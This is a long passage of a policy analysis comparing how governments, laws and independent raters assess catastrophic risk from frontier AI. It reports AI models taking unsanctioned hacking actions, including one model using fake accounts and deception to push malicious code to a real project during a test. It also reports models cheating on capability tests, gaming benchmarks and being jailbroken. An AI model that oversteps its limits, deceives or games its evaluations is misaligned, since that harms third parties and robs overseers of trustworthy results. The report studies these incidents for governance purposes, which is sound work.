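| UK AISI | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers | No |
| US CAISI | About $15 million this year | By agreement with developers | No |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, many of them not on testing | Partly by agreement, with legal powers behind it | Yes |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Little | No |

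Access to classified information is harder to compare. AISI works with the UK's intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and its interim director came from one of them. The EU has no spy agency and depends on the intelligence its member states share. China's counterpart, launched in 2025, is a network of existing research institutions rather than a single testing body.

### What they have published

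None of the four bodies in the table has published a probability of an AI catastrophe. They have published a lot of other work, and AISI has published the most.

Some of the institutes' work tracks capabilities over time. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters for marginal risk because a developer's safeguards on a closed model limit access to a capability only until a downloadable model matches it.

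AISI also attacks safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an exercise in which 22 models faced 1.8 million attempts to make them break their rules. Every model did so at least once, and the attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. This per-attempt rate is not an attacker's overall chance of success, because a determined attacker will try more than 29 times. AISI did not name the models, so a regulator could not have used the results to compare companies.

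AISI has named developers and models in its more recent work. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also tested the internal monitoring systems of frontier companies, which few outsiders other than METR have been able to do. It found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so some of its scores need careful reading.

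The UK and US institutes jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, and an international network of institutes has run shared exercises on AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. These exercises help the institutes agree on measurement methods, but the institutes haven't tried to agree on how likely a disaster is.

### From a test score to a probability

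Turning a test score into a probability is difficult partly for technical reasons. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a system can do. A failed test shows much less, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the system can do. AISI has run into this problem itself. When it let agents use more computing power than standard tests allow, both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed.

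A clean test result is informative only about failures common enough to show up in the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage of AI safety research and found no confirmed case. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no sabotage. If the true rate were 1% per trial, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Even then, a developer whose agents run 100 million tasks a year could expect up to 100 cases of sabotage a year. These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in deployment.

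An example safety case that AISI published in 2025 goes further towards a risk estimate. Hired attackers measure how much effort it takes to get past an AI model's safeguards, and a model of human behaviour estimates how many would-be criminals would give up before then. In an invented example, if 100 groups a year wanted help with an attack and the safeguards put off 80 of them, 20 would get through. The hired attackers' effort is measurable, but a company can't measure how many groups there are or how easily they give up.

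AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. No published AISI result shows how much difference this makes, and the most useful such results would probably be secret.

### Likelihoods in the national risk register

British officials already estimate the probability of disasters, including deliberate ones. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. For each danger, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version of the event that is severe but not wildly improbable. Officials then estimate how likely that scenario is from past data and models, or from expert judgement where those aren't available. Outside experts challenge the results. For malicious attacks, officials consider who intends to attack, what those people can do, and how vulnerable the target is.

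The 2025 edition sorts the answers into five bands:

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% |

The likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and has the highest impact rating.

These bands would be precise enough to show the main disagreements about AI. The LEAP experts' median of 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 would score 2, while the Delphi study's 21.5% would score 4. An official choosing between those scores would have to say which experts they believed.

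The UK government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure that makes other dangers worse. In 2025 it moved such risks into a separate analysis that describes them in words, without likelihood scores. This is reasonable for job losses or a slow decline in trust, but it fits poorly with an engineered epidemic or a rogue deployment, which could happen within weeks. AI might still raise the score for a biological attack or a cyberattack, but readers of the national risk register couldn't tell how much of the score was due to AI.

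The register would also need a different kind of scenario, because a "reasonable" worst case is designed to exclude the most extreme and improbable outcomes, which are the ones that concern people who fear extinction. But the government already has most of what it needs, including experience using incomplete intelligence to make numerical estimates of what terrorists might do. AI is missing from the scored list because of how the government classified it, and officials are already willing to estimate other rare disasters.

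### A test that reached a real project

AISI's most important finding of 2026 came from the July test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real software project. The institute had meant only to compare seven models on two simulated computer networks. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

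The test consisted of 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, but this is a poor estimate of any underlying rate because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, which left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed access to the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions.

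The incident doesn't provide a rate, but it should change estimates that put the chance of such behavior close to zero, which were wrong. A model persistently used deception to finish a task without being told to deceive anyone, and in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. This weakens the explanation that the model thought the scenario was fictional.

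The test also created some of the danger it was measuring. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and nobody noticed until July 28, when general security monitoring picked up suspicious traffic. Staff shut everything down within about an hour. Private testers have the same problem. The four break-ins Anthropic disclosed all happened in tests built by one outside partner. As models become more capable, a government that insists on testing them at full strength will need laboratories that can contain them, much as it does for dangerous viruses.

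AISI responded by tightening internet access, building live monitoring and planning an outside review by METR. Because AISI evaluates other organisations' safeguards, its own need outside review too. AISI also funds METR, which is slightly awkward, but it had to turn to METR because so few organisations can do this work.

### Governments' own interests

The House Science Committee (2026) describes NIST's mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. NIST justified its request for more CAISI funding partly by citing "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An official whose budget depends on that aim has a reason to find American models safer than Chinese ones.

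CAISI's best-known public reports are about Chinese models, and it found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. The findings may be entirely correct, but choosing whose models to test, and on what, can favour one side even if every measurement is honest, just as an issuer can pick the most favourable of several honest ratings.

Politics can also raise an estimate. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A government hostile to one developer could press its experts to rate that company's models as more dangerous than a rival's. This would distort comparisons between companies more than a general bias towards industry, which would affect all of them alike.

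Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and by November CAISI still had no permanent head. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, which a White House official attributed to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more money and influence to the center, whose experts had little influence where they were.

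In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but some work has come out by other routes. In July AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In October the company Scale AI released a chemical risk test developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

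The UK also has conflicts of interest, though less dramatic ones. AISI belongs to a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and it has signed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Most of the models it tests are American, and their developers could withdraw access at any time. Its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that these pressures haven't made it timid.

### The framework nobody can read

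On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order stated it created no mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal journal, found that the order cited no law that would allow one.

The order also told three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). An official assessment of each leading model's hacking ability may therefore exist, but it would not cover catastrophe risk as a whole, and the public has no right to see it.

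The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took them offline. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of vetting to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

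The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left, both called the result licensing in all but name.

The administration finished the detailed framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that nobody outside the executive branch could tell how officials decide which models to approve. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page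 document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed three exemptions for it, covering classified material, secrets protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest foreign spies. It is harder to see why these reasons justify keeping secret all seven pages of a scheme that is meant to be voluntary. If officials approve a model under this framework, people will take that as a sign that it is safe, without knowing which dangers the officials considered or how much risk they were willing to accept. Anthropic at least gives an argument for its "very low" risk estimate, which critics can challenge.

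### Accountability and compulsion

Government secrecy can at least be challenged through Congress and the Freedom of Information Act. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own party, had already asked the White House to let it publish where possible. The Act also forced the government to list what it was withholding, which is how the public knows about the seven-page framework dated July 31. The Act can't be used to make Anthropic list the documents it removed from its risk report, or to make METR list the questions it decided not to ask.

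Voters can replace the people in charge, but this is slow and may only replace one political slant with another. An institute with its own legal standing, a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish would be better protected. The House bill would provide the legal standing. It would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with judging safety.

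The stronger argument for official estimates is that a government can end its institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill. AISI's present access is impressive, but developers granted it voluntarily. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI argued, in remarks the institute published, that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate.

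The Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. That agency can buy cars from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. An AI institute can do much the same with a released model, but it cannot be sure of access to a model that a company uses only internally unless the law requires it.

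## Whom the law makes responsible for the estimate

By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force that require frontier developers to assess the worst risks from their own models. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three leave the first estimate to the developer, but they differ in who checks it, who may read it and the penalties for a bad estimate.

### The EU's Code of Practice

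The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that sell general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must evaluate the model and assess and reduce its systemic risks, but the Act gives little detail on how.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, though Meta said in July 2025 that it would not.

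The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate doesn't have to be a number. The Code's examples of acceptable estimates include a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, the pair "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and the single word "moderate", so Anthropic's "very low" would also qualify.

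Under the EU rules, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The rules set no minimum number of deaths, so harms far smaller than a catastrophe could qualify.

The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. When setting the margin, it must consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Evidence such as Anthropic's bioweapons rating, which Anthropic later had to correct, should widen the margin. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and may use outside forecasts and surveys to do so.

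The company has to give the EU AI Office its full report by the time the model goes on sale, redacting only what national security law requires. The report has to justify the company's conclusion, state what would make the justification fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report every six months.

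The Code lets a company release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before officials read the full report. The public gets at most a summary that omits commercially sensitive material.

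### When outsiders have to test the model

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. Under the Code, evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and reach their conclusions free from its control. This doesn't rule out paying them. Accenture could argue that Anthropic's fees are too small a part of its revenue to make it dependent.

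Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences in behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise it. Counting only known differences is a weakness, because a company that hasn't looked hard for them can still meet the condition.

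The other exception applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so companies may often have an honest reason to use this exception. But the company runs the search and decides how much the missing evidence matters.

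Even when outsiders take part, their role under the Code is only to test the model, and the company turns their results into an estimate of risk. An evaluator who found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen would have no formal say in whether the company called the resulting danger "moderate" or "critical".

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could publish their own risk estimate, but they aren't required to.

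### Enforcement since August

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to order companies to reduce risks and to restrict or recall a model, in addition to demanding documents and testing models. Its fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

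Fines are for breaches of duty, and an estimate can be wrong without any breach. If a company used the best available methods and was still wrong by a factor of a hundred, it would have to correct its report, and the Commission could order it to act, but it might not be fined.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk. The requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

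In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, which began in testing.

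The Commission still prefers to start with informal technical talks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's planned staffing looks inadequate.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't limit the probability of such an incident, so a company could find a 10% chance of one and still release the model if its own published framework allowed this.

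The law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to use any. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

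SB 53 goes further than the EU Code on models a company uses only internally. The Code requires signatories to assess risk throughout development, but the full report to officials is due only when a model goes on the market. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This rule would cover Anthropic's internal Model 2. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't judge how well the rule is working. The office's yearly public reports, due from January 2027, will cover safety incidents.

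A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Good faith seems easy to show for Anthropic's corrected bioweapons rating, but lawyers could dispute at length whether overlooking the contractor platforms was reasonable.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Under that ban, a court could have decided that a company's estimate was too low. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version drops the ban and largely copies California's definitions and disclosure duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report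 a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Developers have not yet had to comply with the law, which sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

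The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the pledge, which gives the outside auditor the narrow job of assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could find that all of these work without forming a view on how likely a catastrophe is. None of the four layers includes a published estimate, and each company picks its own auditor.

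Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Its text leaves open turning the commitments into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in embedded assessors, but Anthropic had promised to do so before the signing, so the accord may not be the reason.

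### Three bills that would give officials the last word

Members of Congress have proposed moving the final judgement to the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, all of which would let officials block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before an advanced model is released, so the government would have to judge every such model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards, and the company's judgement would probably stand unless officials intervened.

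None of the three was law as of December 4, 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

### Should the developer go first?

There are practical reasons to start with the developer. It is the only party present throughout training, so the Code requires lighter checks at set points along the way. The developer can also test while a company arranges and waits for outside evaluation. That takes eight weeks if the company spends 20 business days looking for an evaluator and then allows another 20 for the work, which the Code suggests as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

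Responsibility is a better argument for developer-produced estimates than it first appears. California can penalise a company for a misleading statement about risk only because the company had to make a statement in the first place. If officials wrote the estimate instead, a company whose model caused a disaster could point out that the government had called the model safe.

The case against making the developer responsible for the first estimate is that whoever writes it decides what it covers. Under the Code, the company writes the scenarios, sets the tiers, words the result and picks the older model that a new one is compared with. The list of four compulsory risks stops the company from ignoring any of those categories, but it can still leave out a way that harm could happen within one.

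*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, which uses the industry's expertise but has others independently verify its safety claims and risk assessments. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill. Drawing partly on the history of consumer products and energy, Bommasani and colleagues argued that companies still disclose too little in key areas for the public to rely on their accounts. They therefore favoured third-party evaluation, with "safe harbors" to protect the evaluators, so that the public could learn more than developers chose to disclose.

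SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the California report came out, adopted much of the report's advice on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reporting. It did not include safe harbours for evaluators or require anyone to hire an evaluator. The EU Code's ban on retaliation is closer to what the report recommended than SB 53 is.

### Who estimates and who can overrule

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
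|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the estimate | Developer | Developer | Developer | No estimate required |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions; the Commission may test it too | No outside check required | No outside check required, though a state office has oversight | An outside auditor checks the controls |
| Who sees the result | AI Office in full, the public in summary at most | The public in summary; the state also gets confidential summaries on internal use | Much as in California | A committee of the company's board |
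| Is a number required? | No | No | No | No |
| What if it is wrong? | The developer must correct it; the Commission can restrict or recall the model and fine breaches of duty | Up to $1 million for a misleading statement, unless reasonable and in good faith | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations | No legal penalty |

In the EU, a company makes the estimate and the Commission can overrule it. The three American bills would also give these roles to separate parties. But the party that can overrule the estimate does not have to make its own. The Commission can read the company's whole argument, test the model and order its withdrawal without stating how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

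## Comparing developers and dividing the work of estimation

Insurers setting premiums, governments choosing suppliers and regulators deciding which company to inspect first all need to know how developers compare. The best-known comparisons grade companies' safety practices, mostly because that is what the companies disclose.

### Letter grades for safety practices

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used published documents, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, who volunteered, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and each decided how to weight the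 indicators. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas with equal weight.

Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling much more capable systems.

None of the indicators estimates the chance of a catastrophe, and some have little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute also kept DeepSeek in the index even though none of DeepSeek's models was among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies. DeepSeek, which got an F, could easily pose a lower catastrophe risk than Anthropic, which got a C+.

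Several of the experts have strong views about the industry. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. Experts who think the whole industry is reckless may give every company lower grades, but this would mostly leave the companies' ranking unchanged.

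### Percentages for written promises

SaferAI, the French nonprofit that builds risk models of cyberattacks, has a narrower and more transparent method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' written frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, with equal weight for each group. Scores on each criterion range from 0% if the framework doesn't mention it to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

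Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a specific score. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none published probabilities for its risk scenarios.

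The two organisations both graded five companies:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |

The rankings are almost the same, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when it assembled the material on safety frameworks. SaferAI's ranking also depends on its equal weights. Doubling the weight of risk analysis would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and doubling the weight of risk treatment would move Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

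SaferAI has a stake in one of the results because it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this. The scores are also somewhat dated. They cover the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written promises can differ a lot from practice. For instance, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

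### Disclosure changes the score

A company can look better or worse just because it discloses more. The Future of Life Institute's index gives credit for openness but also includes an indicator for publicly reported safety incidents. Anthropic disclosed after the July edition that its bioweapons filters had been off for contractors. In the next edition, the experts could reward the company for admitting the lapse and mark it down for having had one. A rival that kept quiet about the same lapse would receive neither the credit nor the penalty. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

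Developers often publish nothing about a model's safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine of those results appeared by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. Someone compiling an index could assume the worst about every model without a disclosure, as buyers do in Grossman's model, but then those 813 models would all get the same score.

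Running the same tests on every model avoids this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes results for each model. In November, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The second rate is about twice the first, but the difference in risk may be smaller. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 96% chance against the second. Outsiders also can't run these tests on models that companies keep for internal use.

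### Six ways to divide the work

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025) proposes nine criteria for choosing who designs tests of AI models. The criteria are applied in two steps, first to identify which candidates are capable of the work and then to decide which of those are suitable. The same order makes sense for risk estimates, since an assessor who lacks the information or skill to do the job is of little use, even with no conflicts of interest. Estimates used to compare companies also have to be comparable with one another.

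| Arrangement | Information | Skill | Freedom from a stake | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate with an outside audit | Best | High | Only the auditor can have it | Poor |
| Two separate estimates, published together | Good if the outsider has access | High | One of the two can have it | Good if one outsider covers every company |
| Assigned assessors, paid from pooled funds | Good if the law guarantees access | High, but few people have it | Strong | Good if assessors' work overlaps |
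| Regulator's own model | Depends on legal powers | Hard to hire | Strong, apart from politics | Strong |
| Panel's probabilities plus each company's test results | Limited to what tests measure | Strong in forecasting | Strong if outsiders run the tests | Strong for risks with good tests |
| Insurance prices | Whatever insurers can demand | Strong on ordinary losses | The insurer loses money if it is wrong, up to a limit | Good for identical policies |

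### Auditing the developer's estimate

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for audits. It defines four assurance levels for how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so an audit could give high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
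|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside, and a little internal information | Already possible |
| 2 | Months | Internal documents, logs and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3 | Years | The inner workings of every model, and any area of concern | Not yet possible |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough about systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

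Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for those closest to the state of the art. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic looks most like the second, though it addressed a single question. At these two levels an auditor can catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud, and a company that says only that it passed an audit omits this important limitation.

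They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one system can be misleading about the rest. For example, an auditor who tested only the public version of Claude could have missed that the bioweapons filters were off for contractors.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Many of the paper's co-authors work at organisations that might carry out audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and an AI insurance firm. Having some stake in the demand for audits is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't make their standards for auditors less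 sensible.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss seven choices about how assessors should work inside a company: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, on what terms, what to publish and whom to alert about serious problems. They recommend continuous assessment, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refuses a request should have to give the assessor a specific reason. Assessors should publish detailed reports at least quarterly and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They should report serious or unresolved problems to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nobody acts on them.

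Practice is still far from this. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Even a thorough audit does little to make companies comparable. An auditor who starts from Anthropic's argument about sabotage and another who starts from OpenAI's capability thresholds will answer different questions, and both companies could pass. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law, but two developers could comply fully while one posed ten times as much risk as the other.

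### Evidence before certificates

Cotra has a more basic objection to starting with audits. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model can do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce and publish much more evidence about the risk before anyone concentrates on certifying claims. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong and find ways to test them.

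Publishing the evidence would help companies learn from each other, since sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. It would also involve scientists from outside the industry. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster AI development than company employees do, so they might prefer different trade-offs between safety and speed.

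Cotra's argument seems right for misalignment. METR learned more by measuring how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating than it could have by checking whether "low" was the correct word. The argument is weaker for claims about plain facts. An auditor could check today whether a company's filters cover every platform and whether it ran the tests it reported, without waiting for the science to mature. Outsiders could do both, but there are so few of them that time spent certifying claims mostly reduces the time they have to investigate.

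Publication also has a cost, because evidence about how AI speeds up AI research could help other developers move faster too.

### Two estimates side by side

An outsider could make a separate estimate instead of reviewing the developer's, and both parties could publish their numbers together. Each would have to commit to a number before seeing the other's.

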